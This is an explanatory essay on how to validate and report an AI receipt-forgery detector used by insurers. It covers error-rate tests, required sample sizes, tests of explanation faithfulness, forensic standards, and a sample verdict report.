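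The clearest requirement is in American credit law. A lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons, and the official commentary on Regulation B requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender's detector flags a payslip because of compression but the refusal letter cites the font, the letter would appear to breach that requirement, even if the payslip was forged and the fonts differed. But the lender could probably comply by truthfully writing that it was unable to verify the applicant's income, without explaining anything about the detector.

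## How should such a system be tested and its verdict reported?

None of these rules specifies how to test a receipt checker, so an insurer has to design a test or rely on the vendor's. *Validation in Forensic Science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the most useful general guide. It treats validation as evidence that a method meets stated requirements for an intended use. Somebody has to define the use and the requirements, measure the method's performance within those limits, and decide whether it is good enough.

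### A protocol for the receipt checker

"The system detects forged receipts" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that, for photographs, scans and screenshots of printed garage receipts, the system flags fewer than 0.1% of genuine receipts and at least 80% of those with an altered total. The claim should also state how the verdict will be used, for example that flagged receipts go to an investigator. This claim doesn't cover handwritten receipts or restaurant bills, so verdicts on them would have no established error rate.

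The insurer then freezes everything that can affect the verdict: the model, the prompt, the settings, the program that resizes the photograph, any forensic tools, and the score above which a receipt counts as forged. This is necessary because error rates apply only to the combination that the testers ran. The University of Siena's image system, for instance, gave very different results with a different judge model.

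The genuine receipts should come straight from garages, with a ledger entry for each. Receipts from old claims that the insurer paid would be cheaper, but if 1% of them were fraudulent, 3,000 "genuine" receipts would include about 30 forgeries, and the system would be marked wrong for flagging them. Cuellar and colleagues point out that a firearms study need not include every type of gun, but researchers must first establish the full range and then sample from it. Similarly, the insurer could count how many of last year's receipts were scans, photographs and screenshots, note which makes of till printed them, and choose garages to match.

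The testers make the forgeries from other genuine receipts, and send the forged and genuine receipts through the same phones and messaging apps so that the detector can't tell them apart by their compression. Forgeries from past claims are a useful addition, but they include only those that somebody caught, which were probably easier to detect.

*Minimum Requirements for Testing Tools Used in Digital and Multimedia Forensics* (2024), from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence in the US, puts less weight on realism. It notes that laboratory-made material can target the functions that matter most, and that real-world material may add no confidence. That is fair when testing whether a tool works at all, but realism matters when estimating an error rate, because the rate depends on how often each kind of receipt turns up.

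For each receipt, the testers record the system's output next to the receipt's type, quality and condition, as Swofford and colleagues recommend. Anyone can then work out the rate for blurred screenshots alone.

Before running the system, the testers publish a dated plan that states the number of receipts, the subgroups, the pass marks, and how they will handle inconclusive verdicts and unreadable files. PCAST compares this with clinical trials, where changing the criteria afterwards compromises the result. Without such a plan, a vendor could look at the verdicts and then exclude every false accusation by calling those receipts "unsuitable".

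The vendor may pay for the test but should not run it. Drug companies already fund trials that independent doctors conduct. Independent testers also publish results that a vendor might not. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports an audit in which five detectors together labelled 13.33% of authentic images as AI-generated, and one detector mislabelled 40%. If all five were tested on the same number of authentic images, the other four averaged under 7%, so the combined rate describes none of them well.

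The test receipts should arrive through the insurer's normal channel, so that the vendor cannot recognise them and treat them specially. Afterwards the testers should publish the plan and every output. They can restrict images with personal details to researchers who agree to protect those details. Some images should stay secret, because the collection would be useless for testing the next version if a vendor had trained on all of it.

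### How many receipts?

By the bound for error-free tests, supporting a false positive rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence requires

(1 − 0.001)^*n* ≤ 0.05, and therefore *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The testers need to run the system on about 3,000 independent genuine receipts without a false accusation. If they allow one false accusation, they need about 4,740 receipts, and if they allow two, they need about 6,300.

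A system that meets the limit may still fail the test. If its true error rate were 0.05%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 receipts without an error. A test of about 19,400 receipts that allowed up to 12 errors would raise its chance of passing to 82%, so a vendor with a good product has a reason to want a larger test.

Making a claim about each subgroup takes even more receipts. Suppose the 3,000 divide evenly into scans, camera photographs, screenshots and images from messaging apps. A clean result on the 750 receipts in a group supports only the claim that the group's rate is below 0.4%. Supporting a limit of 0.1% for every group takes about 3,000 receipts from each, or 12,000 in total. If each of the four claims is made at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 19%. To be 95% confident in all four together, the testers need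 about 4,380 receipts per group, or 17,520 in total.

All these numbers assume independent receipts. If the testers take *m* receipts from each till, a standard approximation from survey statistics gives the effective number:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how alike the system's errors are on receipts from the same till, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the system gets all of a till's receipts right or all of them wrong). The table shows how much evidence 3,000 error-free receipts provide if they come from 300 tills, ten from each.

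| *ρ* | Effective number of receipts | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% |

An error-free test gives no direct estimate of *ρ*, because there are no errors to compare. It is safer to count tills instead of receipts, and the best design takes one receipt from each of 3,000 tills. Even then, the tills may share software or a printer model.

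### One examiner in every office

When the same model examines every case, it can repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. Suppose an insurer receives a million genuine receipts a year and the false positive rate is 0.1%. A thousand honest customers will be flagged whether people or software examine the receipts. People's mistakes would probably be scattered across all customers, but the software's could all fall on customers of the few dozen garages whose tills print totals in a second font. If those customers complain and the insurer runs the receipts through the software again, it may well get the same answer.

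Swofford and colleagues note that an error rate poorly describes repeated faults in deterministic code, which has no random element. The insurer also needs a list of the conditions known to cause errors.

Running a detector again is a weaker check than asking a second, independent examiner. Writing for the Texas District and County Attorneys Association, Kaminar objected that PCAST relied on studies without the checks that laboratories use to catch an analyst's errors, so error rates in practice should be lower. This is a reasonable point about people, particularly when the checker works independently. If two independent examiners each wrongly flag 2% of genuine receipts, both will flag the same one 0.04% of the time. A deterministic detector with the same error rate will repeat its errors on a second run, so both runs will wrongly flag the same receipt 2% of the time. Averaging several runs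 of a model whose output varies randomly reduces that variation but not the errors that all the runs share. Using another vendor's detector helps more, although SWGDE warns that even independently developed tools can have the same underlying problem.

An advantage of software is that a test of a frozen detector also applies to other insurers that use the same version and settings on similar receipts. One laboratory's error rates, by contrast, may be a poor guide to those of another laboratory's staff.

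An updated system should be tested as if it were a new examiner. SWGDE recommends testing many forensic tools before first use and after major updates, and testing in-house tools at every revision. The stricter rule suits neural detectors, because it is hard to tell from a version number how much the verdicts have changed. A vendor that hosts the model may also change it without notice. The insurer can detect this by submitting a fixed set of receipts every day and checking that the scores stay the same.

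Retesting is fairly quick once the collection exists, but repeated attempts weaken the result. Suppose a vendor tests 20 versions, each on fresh receipts, and every version has an actual false positive rate of exactly 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of passing with no false positives, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The testers should therefore publish the failed attempts too.

Validation can also go out of date even if the detector has not changed. New editing programs may lower its sensitivity, and new phones may raise its false positive rate. Swofford and colleagues therefore treat validation as a continuing process. The insurer could add a few hundred recent receipts and forgeries to the test set each quarter, and stop using the old figures if performance falls outside limits it set in advance.

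### Tests beyond the error rate

A system can meet its error-rate targets even if gossip affects its verdicts, it is easy to fool, or its explanations misstate the reasons for those verdicts. Each of these problems needs a separate test. The pass marks below are invented, and testers would have to set their own before starting.

| Property | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Photograph 300 forged receipts twice each, in different light | The verdict differs for at most 8 |
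| Irrelevant context | Submit 600 genuine receipts with and without a note about earlier fraud flags | The note turns no verdict into "forged" |
| Deliberate disguise | Give an outside team a fixed time to make 200 forgeries harder to detect | The system still catches at least 140 |
| Grounding | Have people check one cited feature on each of 300 receipts | At most 8 features are missing |
| Faithfulness | Remove the cited feature from 200 flagged receipts and rerun only the detector | The verdict changes for at least 188 |

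If the items are independent, passing the repeatability or grounding test supports a failure rate below 5%, and passing the context test supports a failure rate below 0.5%. Under the same assumption, 188 changed verdicts out of 200 support a change rate above 90%.

The repeatability test uses forged receipts because a detector that clears nearly every genuine receipt would pass too easily on genuine ones. The testers should also submit the same file several times, and a deterministic system should return the same score each time. The context test should run through the insurer's whole pipeline, even if the detector is supposed to receive only the image, because a file name or a handler's note may also reach it.

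Confidence bounds calculated from sampled receipts don't apply to deliberate disguise, because a forger can look for the particular changes that the system misses. When a team tests the system with disguised forgeries, the result depends on the team's skill, time and knowledge of the detector. The testers should publish those details alongside the number of forgeries caught, but keep the methods that evaded detection confidential.

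The people who check grounding should not know which receipts are genuine. The testers should give them some explanations that belong to other receipts, to see whether the checkers agree with whatever they read. The checkers also need explanations of wrong verdicts, but a good detector gives few wrong verdicts in the main test. The testers can get more from a separate set of difficult genuine receipts, such as blurred receipts and receipts with two fonts. They should leave that set out of the overall false positive rate.

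To test whether an explanation is faithful, testers also need to edit features it did not cite, as a control. A system that fails this test may still give well-validated verdicts, but its reasons should be labelled as observations or left out.

### Who sets the pass mark?

PCAST wrote that the acceptable error rate depends on context. In 2018, critics at the American Academy of Forensic Sciences complained that PCAST had nevertheless set its limits arbitrarily. The criticism is partly right, because no experiment can determine how many false accusations are worth accepting to catch one more fraud. But that is a reason to set the limits openly and before the test.

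The vendor shouldn't set the passing standard, since it gains from a pass. The insurer shouldn't set it alone either, because it loses money on missed frauds while customers bear much of the harm of false accusations. A regulator could set a minimum after hearing from both insurers and consumer groups, and courts could still require more. Swofford and colleagues observe that calling a method acceptable does not give others the information to assess that decision, so the testers should publish their measurements as well as the pass.

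Whether a system is accurate enough depends heavily on how its verdicts are used. Suppose 1% of 10,000 insurance claims include a forged receipt, and the system flags 80% of forged receipts and 0.1% of genuine ones. It would flag 80 forged receipts and about 10 genuine ones. That is excellent for screening, where a flag leads to a phone call to the garage. But if a flag were treated as proof of fraud, about one in nine accused customers would be honest.

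If the insurer wanted no more than one honest customer in every 100 flagged, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.008%. To support a claim of that rate, the detector would have to classify about 36,700 independent genuine receipts without an error. Asking the garage for its own copy of the receipt is much easier. For unselected claims, the insurer can therefore use the detector to choose which ones to investigate, but the proof has to come from the investigation.

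### What the standards cover

Two sets of international standards provide the general framework. ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of all testing laboratories, and the ISO 21043 series applies similar requirements to forensic work, including analysis, interpretation and reporting. Swofford and colleagues caution that neither guarantees valid results or gives detailed instructions for a validation study. They partly fill that gap with their own principles, which call for performance figures both in general and for circumstances like those of the case, but include no separate test for machine-written reasons.

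SWGDE's guidance on tools seems not to cover a system that declares a receipt forged and explains why, because it expressly excludes "software used for interpretive purposes". It does cover a similar case. Examiners who use image-editing software to detect edits must first test the software on known material that includes a changed file. NIST's registry of forensic standards lists an earlier version of the guidance.

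SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* covers the interpretation, but for human examiners. Examiners should consider both the picture and the file's structure, limit irrelevant case information, and report the features they observed, including those that support their opinion. They should not give numerical probabilities without a scientific foundation. A comparably trained person must review the result independently. If the rule about reporting features were applied to a machine, it would ensure at most that the explanation is grounded, not that it is faithful. Of the more than 100 published documents SWGDE lists, only one, a 2021 overview of video analysis, has artificial intelligence in its title.

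The main European guidance on expressing conclusions is the 2015 guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), which Biedermann covers in *Guidance documents for evaluative reporting in forensic science*. The guideline asks examiners to weigh their findings under at least two competing propositions, which is the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio. This would be better than reporting only a verdict of "forged". The guideline covers the strength of the findings, but it doesn't address whether a written explanation identifies what affected a neural network's score.

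The international standards organisation ASTM is at an early stage of writing a standard for AI in forensic laboratories. Its draft, *New Practice for Establishing Governance for the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), covers accountability, risk and the management of a system over its lifetime. According to the draft's rationale, forensic laboratories have no minimum requirements for setting up such systems. ASTM's *Subcommittee E30.16 on AI and Machine Learning for Forensic Science* lists the draft as the group's only proposed standard and lists no active ones. An insurer that wants tested explanations will have to write that requirement into its contract with the vendor.

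### Cost, speed and fairness

Swofford and colleagues acknowledge that validation can be complex and costly, and that many laboratories do it alone. If a documented receipt cost £10 to collect, 3,000 would cost £30,000 and the four-group test about £175,000. A large insurer could afford that, but a small one might not be able to. Several insurers could share one collection, since they probably receive much the same receipts. The testers can also begin with a few hundred receipts, because a method that does badly in a small test is unlikely to do well in a larger one. They have to specify in the plan beforehand when they will stop.

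A test on 300 clean receipts, which can support a rate below 1%, may be enough for low-risk screening. Citing the flag when refusing a claim is a more demanding use, so an insurer that wants to do this should pay for the larger test.

The objection about speed is harder to answer, because the vendor may have a better model by the time testers finish. The insurer can keep using the frozen version while testers run the new one, but it may miss the newest forgeries. For a system that accuses people, this is usually the better risk. A missed forgery costs the insurer one claim, and the evidence that the old version rarely flags honest customers remains mostly sound, provided their receipts and phones have not changed much.

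In *We’re holding AI to a standard to which we’ve never held humans*, an article on the site of the vendor Magnet Forensics, Epstein objects to the focus on AI's error rates because investigations have always had a margin of error. Few insurers have measured how often their claims handlers wrongly suspect honest customers, but PCAST did hold human examiners to this standard, and several long-established methods failed. An insurer can make the comparison fair by testing its staff on the same receipts. If they wrongly flag 3% and the system 0.5%, that is a good argument for using the system, even though it missed its target of 0.1%.

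### A report on the driver's receipt

People who aren't given an error rate tend to imagine a very low one. PCAST cites an experiment in which mock jurors guessed that fingerprint examiners wrongly declare a match about once in 5.5 million comparisons. Reporting the measured rate with its upper bound corrects that impression. For firearms, the measured rate was 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46, according to PCAST as quoted by the legal scholar David Kaye. Readers also need the sensitivity to judge the value of a finding, and Kaye asks whether a false positive rate is enough to convey that value.

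PCAST rejected phrases such as "negligible" error, and preferred "proposed identification" to "match" because "match" sounds too certain. For the same reason, "flagged as forged" is better than "forged". An upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate means that if the true rate were higher, a test this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%.

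A report on the driver's receipt might look like this, with all the figures invented:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Item** | Photograph of a garage receipt, sent through a messaging app |
| **System** | Receipt checker 4.2, with the same settings that outside testers used; it received only the image |
| **Result** | Flagged as forged (score 0.97, threshold 0.5) |
| **Genuine receipts in the test** | 3,300: none flagged, 3,020 cleared, 280 inconclusive. Among conclusive results, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.1%. |
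| **Forged receipts in the test** | 1,000: 860 flagged, 60 cleared, 80 inconclusive. Sensitivity was 86%, with a lower bound of about 84%. |
| **Receipts like this one** | No false accusations in 640 conclusive results for genuine photographs from messaging apps, so the rate could be as high as 0.5%. The system caught 150 of 200 forgeries of this kind. |
| **Known weakness** | In a separate set of difficult receipts, the system wrongly flagged 9 of 40 from tills that print totals in a second font. |
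| **Limits** | The result does not show who changed the receipt or why. The probability of forgery also depends on the other evidence and on how common forgery is among such claims. |
| **Stated reason** | The digits in the total are in a different font from the rest of the receipt. A document examiner has confirmed the difference. |
| **Tested status of the reasons** | Grounding: passed (294 of 300 cited features were present). Faithfulness: failed (removing the cited feature changed 121 of 200 verdicts; the pass mark was 188). Do not assume that the font caused this verdict. |
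| **Next step** | Ask the garage for its own copy and for another receipt from the same till. |
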